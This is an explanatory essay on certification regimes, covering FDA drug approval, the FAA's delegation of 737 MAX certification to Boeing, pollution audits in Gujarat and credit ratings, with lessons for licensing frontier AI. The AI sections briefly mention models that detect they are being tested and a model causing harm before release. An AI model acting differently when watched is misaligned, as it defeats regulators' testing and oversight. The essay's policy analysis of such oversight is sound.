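The FDA learns about trials before they start, which makes it hard for a company to hide the ones that fail. Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who once reviewed drugs for the agency, measured what this is worth. In 2008 he and his colleagues compared FDA files on 12 antidepressants with the medical journals. The files held 74 trials with 12,564 patients. *Shortcomings of Trials Assessing Antidepressants in the Management of Irritable Bowel Syndrome*, a later review, gives the breakdown:

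| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The agency judged 51% of the trials positive. Published reports covered 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, looked positive. The average gap between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The drugs did beat placebo in the full data, but the published figure was about a third too high, which gave doctors an exaggerated idea of the benefit.

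The problem has shrunk since. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 appeared as negative, 6 never appeared, and the company published the other 2 only in a pooled analysis with a favourable headline result. The exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05. Turner and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to rules that made companies register trials publicly, although the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines for breaches of those rules.

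The FDA can see every trial and still approve a drug that failed most of them. In 2011 it approved vilazodone, one of the four drugs, which had two positive trials and five negative ones. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug passes a given trial by luck about 2.5% of the time. It would pass two trials out of two only 0.06% of the time, but it would pass at least two out of seven about 1.2% of the time, roughly nineteen times as often. The agency had a possible reason to discount some of the failures, since three of the five failed trials used doses of 20 milligrams or less, while the successful trials used 40. A certifier who knew only about the two successes could not have asked whether that reason was good enough.

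The public doesn't automatically see everything the agency sees, either. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* drew on FDA files on six antidepressants, obtained by request, and found that the released documents left out key results for nine trials, all of which had failed to show a significant benefit.

### Fees and deadlines

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications, and in return the agency has promised faster decisions. The target has been 10 months for a standard application since 1997 and 6 months for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Critics said the fees would make the agency depend on the companies it regulates. The fees now fund most of its work on human drugs.

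The FDA depends on drug companies' fees less than an auditor depends on a client it wants to keep. Congress sets the terms of the fees, and a company pays whether or not its drug is approved and can't take its application to a competing agency. But the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its new performance targets with the industry, so companies have some influence as a group.

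The targets made reviews faster, with the average time falling from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, suspected that the targets also affected the quality of decisions. With Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, he collected the approval times of new drugs from 1950 to 2004 and looked for changes after the deadlines took effect. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), they found that approvals clustered in the weeks just before a deadline.

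They then compared the drugs' later safety records. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind the FDA uses. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal figure runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

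Relias Media's *News Briefs* reports that drugs approved after the deadline had fewer later problems than those approved just before it. If the problems arose only because hard cases take longer, the drugs approved after the deadline should have done worst. The finding fits Carpenter's explanation that reviewers under time pressure cut short the final discussions, but it doesn't prove it, since nobody assigned drugs to the deadline at random. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal that summer, and the researchers defended their conclusion. In 2012 a new analysis by Carpenter and three other colleagues, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems.

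Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the remedy was more staff and more flexible timing. Going back to slow reviews would also harm patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that quicker access to drugs under the fee law had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Deadlines may cause some false approvals and still do more good than harm by reducing delay.

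### Vioxx

Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, was one of the drugs the FDA approved close to a deadline, in May 1999. Merck promoted it as easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In 2000 a Merck trial with about 8,000 patients confirmed this, but roughly four times as many people had heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen, an older drug. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen was protecting the heart or Vioxx was harming it.

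The journal article about that trial left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Merck had reported them to the FDA, so the agency once again knew more than doctors did, but this time it could do little about it. An advisory panel recommended in February 2001 telling doctors about the risk, but the FDA could not dictate the label's wording and had to negotiate it with Merck. The new label came out in April 2002.

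Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial with 2,586 people testing whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 1.50 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo. A difference of that size is very hard to detect before approval. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each group for three months, those rates would produce about four events against two, which could easily be chance. A few more weeks reviewing the original application would probably not have revealed the danger, but a large trial designed to look for heart problems might have revealed it years earlier.

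David Graham, an FDA safety officer, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007, Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, and Congress gave the FDA power to order new warnings and further studies after approval.

### An FDA for AI

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which became the standard early reference for licensing advanced AI. They pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent a released model from causing harm, and models spread quickly once they exist. They proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and a way to enforce compliance, which could include a licence to develop or deploy the most capable models. The standards would include a risk assessment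 before deployment, outside scrutiny, and monitoring afterwards. Two months earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for a licensing agency in testimony to the US Senate.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as government licensing that depends, at least in part, on a required minimum of experiments. They argue that applying it unchanged to frontier AI would work badly, for four reasons. The regulated product is hard to define. Some possible harms are so poorly understood that nobody can attach probabilities to them. Harm can spread to people who never used the product. And several companies may share the work of building, adapting and deploying a model, so it isn't obvious who should apply. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, and think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some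 of these problems.

An AI product is harder to define than a pill, which has the same contents in every bottle. The AI product can change after approval, and a business customer can connect it to systems the developer has never seen. The FDA already faces a version of this problem with medical software. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from a medical summit that generative AI tools can do so many tasks that it is hard to apply the rule of judging a device by its intended use.

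According to R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance*, guidance the agency completed in August 2025 lets the maker of an AI-based device describe planned changes and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application. A frontier AI regulator could do the same for routine updates, though this would help less with changes nobody foresaw. Salvador proposes approving a model together with its conditions of use, so that running it any other way would be illegal.

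A bigger gap is that AI has no agreed endpoint for judging whether a model is safe to release. Psychiatrists may argue about depression scales, but they have them. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, which a drug can't do. One advantage of AI is that a developer can run a model many thousands of times without risking a patient. If a model gets through 30,000 independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 10,000, provided the trials resemble real use.

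Salvador would have the regulator write a list of requirements while the model is in training, and the developer propose an experiment for each one. The regulator would then check the results before allowing deployment. Drug companies and the FDA similarly discuss endpoints before the big trials, though Salvador takes his scheme mainly from aircraft certification. He admits that writing a complete list and finding reliable experiments for it are two of the five main obstacles. Agreeing on the procedure would be easier than developing the science that both tasks require.

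Drug trials also limit the damage from a mistake, because a toxic compound in the first phase can hurt only the few dozen volunteers who take it. AI companies can release a model in stages too. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model was good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Staged release helps prevent misuse by customers, but it doesn't stop a model from causing harm before release, as in the Medicare break-in.

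Salvador wants approval to begin before training. Any developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would first have to describe the model, predict how its abilities will grow, and show that it can protect the model from thieves. The regulator would monitor progress against those predictions. In the drug system the nearest equivalent is the permission a company needs before its first human trial. Two of the other obstacles he lists concern this part of the plan. Companies could secretly use a model internally before approval, and computing power may be a poor guide to which models are dangerous. (His fifth is the risk of holding back American innovation.)

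The FDA also has thousands of employees and decades of past applications to learn from. No AI regulator has anything similar. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to industry. Supporters of approval can reply that there are far fewer frontier developers than drug companies, so an agency could start small. The FDA began with weak powers and a 60-day limit. That history supports building an agency early, but it gives little reason to trust the agency's first decisions.

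### The idea in 2026

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, repeated the proposal on a podcast in October 2026. He said a drug company has to do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA before it can sell a drug. He thinks society should require at least this for AI, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

The billion-dollar figure makes sense for the whole cost of developing a drug, including the ones that fail, but the trials that decide approval cost much less. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that each one typically costs about $19 million. Even one such trial costs more than thirty times the estimated price of a basic AI audit, so the cost of applying deters weak candidates far more in drug approval than it would in AI auditing.

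In June 2026, OpenAI called for compulsory pre-release testing of the most powerful models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that the company had business motives as well as safety concerns, since such reviews favour large, rich developers over cheaper competitors. Drug approval also favours large companies, since few small ones can afford to go through it alone.

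The US government has so far taken the opposite approach. An executive order in the same month asked developers to submit models voluntarily and ruled out any mandatory licence, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. The order gave the government up to 30 days for each review, cut from 90 in an earlier draft. The FDA takes 6 to 10 months to review a drug after years of trials, and its deadlines may have led it to make mistakes. An AI regulator with 30 days would have to do most of its work before the application arrived, by following the model while the developer is still building it.

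## The Boeing 737 MAX: certification delegated to the manufacturer

Drug companies run their own trials and FDA employees judge the results, but in American aviation the manufacturer's employees also do much of the judging. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before the aircraft enters service, but the agency doesn't have the staff to check every part. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, who also know the aircraft better because they designed it.

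For more than fifty years, the FAA has let company employees make some findings on its behalf. By 2018, four US manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. That figure comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the report's evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and presentations.

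### Who the delegates work for

The current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005. Under it, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit whose members decide whether parts of an aircraft comply with the rules. The FAA writes the rules, chooses which tasks to delegate, audits the unit and remains legally responsible for the result. The agency is supposed to delegate well-understood, low-risk items and keep anything new or safety-critical.

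The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as its delegates, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency even if a manufacturer employed them. Under the newer system, Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 delegates. They communicated with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers, partly because the specialists had been getting too many questions. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that delegates used to know "we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

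The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. The House committee notes that the panel counted just two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

### How MCAS got through

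Boeing designed the MAX to compete with a new Airbus. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different place, and these changes made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted on readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

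In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four delegates knew about it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents.

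Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look familiar. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator for the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so simulator training could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had, and a delegate agreed to the plan. According to the minutes, emphasising a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

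On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. The new version could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from about 0.6. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash. It remains unclear whether Boeing coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

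Boeing didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if the stronger system failed. After MCAS worked against the pilot on a test flight in June 2016, a delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Boeing made minor adjustments but found "No real requirement violation", and the delegate didn't tell the FAA. The agency certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

In October 2018 a newly fitted sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely, but the captain didn't record that they had done this. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 false readings triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six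 minutes after take-off, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Why the FAA missed it

The Speed Trim label is the clearest evidence of concealment, because the minutes record the motive. Boeing's lawyer later told the House committee that the team had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the minutes show that the team reserved that name for internal use. Boeing also knew by August 2017 that a warning meant to appear when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet. It planned, with a delegate's consent, to wait until 2020 to fix this. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault without telling the FAA or the airlines.

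In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA. A jury later acquitted the Boeing pilot who had requested the manual change.

Some of what the FAA needed to know hadn't reached the right people inside Boeing either. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the simulator test had gone so badly. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Teal couldn't have warned the FAA about these problems even if he had told it everything he knew.

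The FAA also delegated too much of the work. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. It had originally kept the safety documents for MCAS, then delegated those too. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the international panel concluded the agency understood too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The panel also found that Boeing hadn't briefed regulators adequately, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Better briefings would have helped, but the FAA would have depended less on briefings if it had kept the MCAS documents.

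The FAA had received warnings about its supervision. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had no comprehensive way to decide how many people it needed to oversee delegates, and that its checks often turned up minor problems such as paperwork errors. In February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, three unions representing FAA staff warned that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe features.

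More information wouldn't have solved every problem with the FAA's oversight. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

The inspector general later concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). If so, an aircraft with a fatal flaw could pass certification even when the regulator and the manufacturer followed the process.

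### Pressure on the delegates and on the FAA

Boeing surveyed its delegates in 2016, when certification of the MAX was at its busiest. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Teal and the head of the MAX programme said they had known about the survey, but they didn't regard pressure as a significant problem.

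FAA staff felt pressure as well. Between October 2019 and February 2020 the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, invited all 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety branch to take a survey, and 1,814 replied. In the division that certifies aircraft, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Across the whole branch, 43% thought the FAA delegated inappropriately, although 69% said they were comfortable reporting safety concerns. These figures may overstate the usual level of discontent, because only a quarter of the staff replied and they did so after two crashes had drawn criticism of the agency.

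In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the inspector general credited the FAA with taking steps to reduce pressure on Boeing's delegates, but doubted that the agency's supervision could reliably identify future high-risk problems at the company. The FAA accepted all 14 of his recommendations.

### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress kept delegation. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, instead tried to repair the flow of information and protect the delegates:

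- A manufacturer seeking approval for a large passenger aircraft must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. Knowingly withholding this can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation.
- The FAA can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
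- Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member of a manufacturer's design-certification unit.
- Supervisors at makers of large aircraft break the law if they interfere with a delegate's work, and the manufacturer's employees have whistleblower protection.

Under the first two rules, the FAA would have learned that MCAS could move the stabiliser by itself, and would have had to examine the four-second assumption before delegating the work. It would still have needed Boeing to disclose the simulator test that contradicted that assumption.

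In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing had made its delegates more independent. It also found that managers could still retaliate against them, particularly through pay and the rankings used to decide furloughs. Boeing still pays the delegates, although the FAA now approves them.

The Act set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could no longer approve large aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval when the deadline arrived in December 2022, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

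### Taking powers away and giving them back

The FAA never fully withdrew Boeing's authorisation. In November 2019 it stopped Boeing's delegates from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in February 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to operate. MCAS was part of the approved design, so an honest inspector would have passed an aircraft that had it.

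FAA officials tried to return these powers to Boeing in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that the officials had used no objective criteria and had based the 787 decision on only three inspections. The plan stopped after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024.

In October 2024 the inspector general reported weaknesses in the FAA's ability to identify and resolve production problems (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*). The FAA later proposed $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). Boeing would have lost about the same amount on three of Southwest's aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training.

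The FAA renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years in May 2025. From 29 September that year, Boeing and the agency alternated weeks issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. The following July, the FAA (2026) announced that production quality had been comparable whichever of them signed, and it returned to Boeing the power to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July. This comparison is better evidence than three inspections. But Boeing knew when its own delegates were signing and that the FAA was comparing the results, so the trial can't show how well the delegates will work once the FAA pays less attention.

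### The case for delegation

US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, put that at one death in 90 million flights. The record excludes both MAX crashes, because the airlines were foreign, and pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers are responsible for much of it. It shows that flying can be very safe while manufacturers do most of the certification work, but it can't prove that delegation makes flying safer.

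Doing without delegates would also be expensive. The FAA has about 400 certification engineers and would need 1,500 more just to replace Boeing's delegates one for one. It might need fewer if many delegates do the work part-time, but the new staff would still have to learn Boeing's designs from Boeing.

The emails support a better argument for delegation. A delegate asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and a delegate raised repeated activation in 2016. Both questions concerned flaws central to the later fatal crashes, and two FAA staff assigned to the 737 might never have thought to ask them. On this view, the delegates had the right expertise but communication with the FAA failed, so Congress was right to fix how delegates report to the regulator. The objection is that communication failed because the delegates worked for Boeing. Nobody will know whether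 the 2020 Act has solved that problem until a delegate has to report something that would cost Boeing a great deal of money.

### Could an AI developer certify its own model this way?

An AI developer's staff, like Boeing's delegates, are likely to notice trouble first. They would need a direct line to a regulator and a duty to use it, which the MAX delegates lacked. Ideally, the developer also couldn't cut their pay in retaliation. The regulator would also need to hear about every important change, since a developer could present a far more capable model as an update to an approved one, much as Boeing presented MCAS as part of Speed Trim.

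The FAA's delegates check parts against detailed rules that the agency has built up over decades, but no comparable rules exist for frontier models. If a regulator followed the FAA's principle of delegating only what is well understood, it would have to make most of the important judgements about frontier AI itself. It would need the expert staff that delegation was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer that certifies its own model isn't acting as a delegate if no agency has the power to refuse approval.

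The FAA's experience with airworthiness certificates applies least to AI. Workers can leave the bolts out of one aircraft and not the next, but every copy of a model's weights is the same, so almost all the risk in AI lies in the design and in how people use it.

Regulators can also learn from mistakes more easily in aviation than in AI. Investigators had flight data from both MAX crashes, and regulators grounded every MAX within days of the second. If an AI model helped someone make a weapon, investigators might never trace the help back to it. If the developer had published the model's weights, no regulator could recall them.

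## Pollution audits and credit ratings: auditors paid by those they judge

Boeing employed the delegates who approved its aircraft. Outside auditors aren't employees, but they usually depend on the company they judge for their fee and their next contract. Researchers have measured how much this distorts auditors' findings in two markets. In the Indian state of Gujarat, they changed how some factories got their pollution auditors, but not others. In the American bond market, rating agencies changed who paid them, and researchers compared the ratings before and after.

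### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the state's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, usually a private firm. The auditor's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. They then sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator, which decided on penalties. People living nearby were exposed to any pollution the audit missed.

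The audit system had strict formal rules. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, that no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and that the board could strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

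### The experiment

The researchers worked with the board on a trial covering all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and put 233, chosen at random, under a new one for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
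- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat readings also measured the plants' actual pollution. Near the end of the second year, the colleges took the same readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed emissions at 408 of the plants.

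| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Chimney dust readings that auditors put just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney dust readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit for chimney dust, while the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the true readings exceeded the limit, and the auditors passed roughly two in three of these violations. In the earlier worked example, an auditor who passed more than 29% of failures was worse than no auditor. The new system cut the share of violations passed to about 14%.

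In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change.

### Did the plants pollute less?

Plants under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less pollution on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports a reduction of 28%. The 0.21 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41, and it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

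Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely rose because the board seldom imposed severe penalties for small violations. When its own inspectors found a plant slightly above a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when a plant exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on them.

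### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part alone.

Because pay for accuracy started a year later, there is some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old one. That fits auditors becoming more honest, but the researchers didn't assign the pay change at random, so another change at the same time could have contributed. Repeat checks also seem to have mattered by themselves, since audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old system after the colleges had recently checked one of the firms' clients.

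Random assignment, adequate fees and checks on auditors' work probably depend on one another. If nobody checks, an auditor can collect a higher fee without doing more work. Checks are less effective if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in business. And an auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warned that the effect might fade after two years if, for example, the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

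The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that a long, expensive trial was needed to show that independent auditors are more honest. The blogger called the old system a very bad baseline, because some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works such as school buildings. Duflo and colleagues had written that they knew of no market in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor. The blogger still thought the trial had helped overcome resistance inside the board.

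The board approved changes to its audits in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, a funder of the study. Since March 2015 its software has assigned auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. But the rules also mention audits that a company assigns itself, and they leave fees to be set in later guidelines. At the end of December the ministry was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

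### Investors stop paying for bond ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell, and a credit rating is an opinion on how likely the borrower is to repay it. John Moody published the first ratings of company bonds in 1909, giving letter grades to most listed railroad bonds. The ratings had no legal force and relied mostly on public information. Nevertheless, *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) finds that investors demanded a higher yield when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied.

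Regulators later began to rely on ratings too. Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold only "investment-grade" bonds, those rated BBB or better, and banks can hold less capital against highly rated securities. Rating agencies therefore act much like certifiers, although no agency approves the bonds for sale.

Investors originally paid for credit ratings, but subscribers could pass them on to others. Rating agencies began charging the issuer, the company that borrows the money, in the early 1970s as cheap photocopying spread (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). Moody's switched in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

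Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the four-year gap to compare Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's rating was the benchmark, since a general change in the bond market would affect both agencies. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's. The difference disappeared after S&P began charging issuers. Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, enough to reduce the yield by about 0.1 percentage points and save an issuer $51,000 a year in interest.

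S&P may have been too harsh before, so the new ratings weren't necessarily wrong. But ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or that had lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern makes it less likely that S&P was just correcting earlier harshness.

Charging investors doesn't guarantee accurate ratings either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An investor allowed to buy only highly rated bonds may want a risky, high-yield bond to get a high rating. Anyone who pays for a judgment can want a false approval if the rules reward it.

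### A third agency enters

Politicians and regulators often suggested competition to remedy the dominance of Moody's and S&P. Becker and Milbourn tested the idea using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry, which made comparisons possible. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and road transport.

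As Fitch's share of the ratings in an industry grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings there, and their ratings became less closely related to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one test, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

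Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict, and found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well there as elsewhere. They found similar results when they used Fitch's growth predicted from its 1995 market shares, which events late in the period couldn't have influenced. Auditor shopping wasn't the main cause, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every public company bond whether or not the issuer paid them.

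The finding is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined it with stronger controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. The effect may also depend on which competitor gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and S&P's ratings of government bonds between 2000 and 2016 rose after Fitch gained share but fell after DBRS, a Canadian agency, gained share. The safest conclusion is that more competition can't be relied on to make ratings more accurate while issuers choose and pay the agencies.

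### Ratings in the 2008 crisis

The ratings that failed in 2008 covered structured products, which banks made by pooling thousands of loans, such as mortgages, and selling the right to the payments in layers. The lowest layers took the first losses, so the top layer was safer than the loans, and agencies often rated it AAA.

How much safer the top layer is depends on whether borrowers default together. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, that happens in fewer than one in a million pools. Now suppose house prices collapse in one case out of 25, and half the loans default when they do, but only about 3% default otherwise. The average default rate is still 5%, but the top layer loses money 4% of the time. An analyst could therefore justify very different ratings by changing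 one assumption, and had no recent nationwide American housing crash to test it against.

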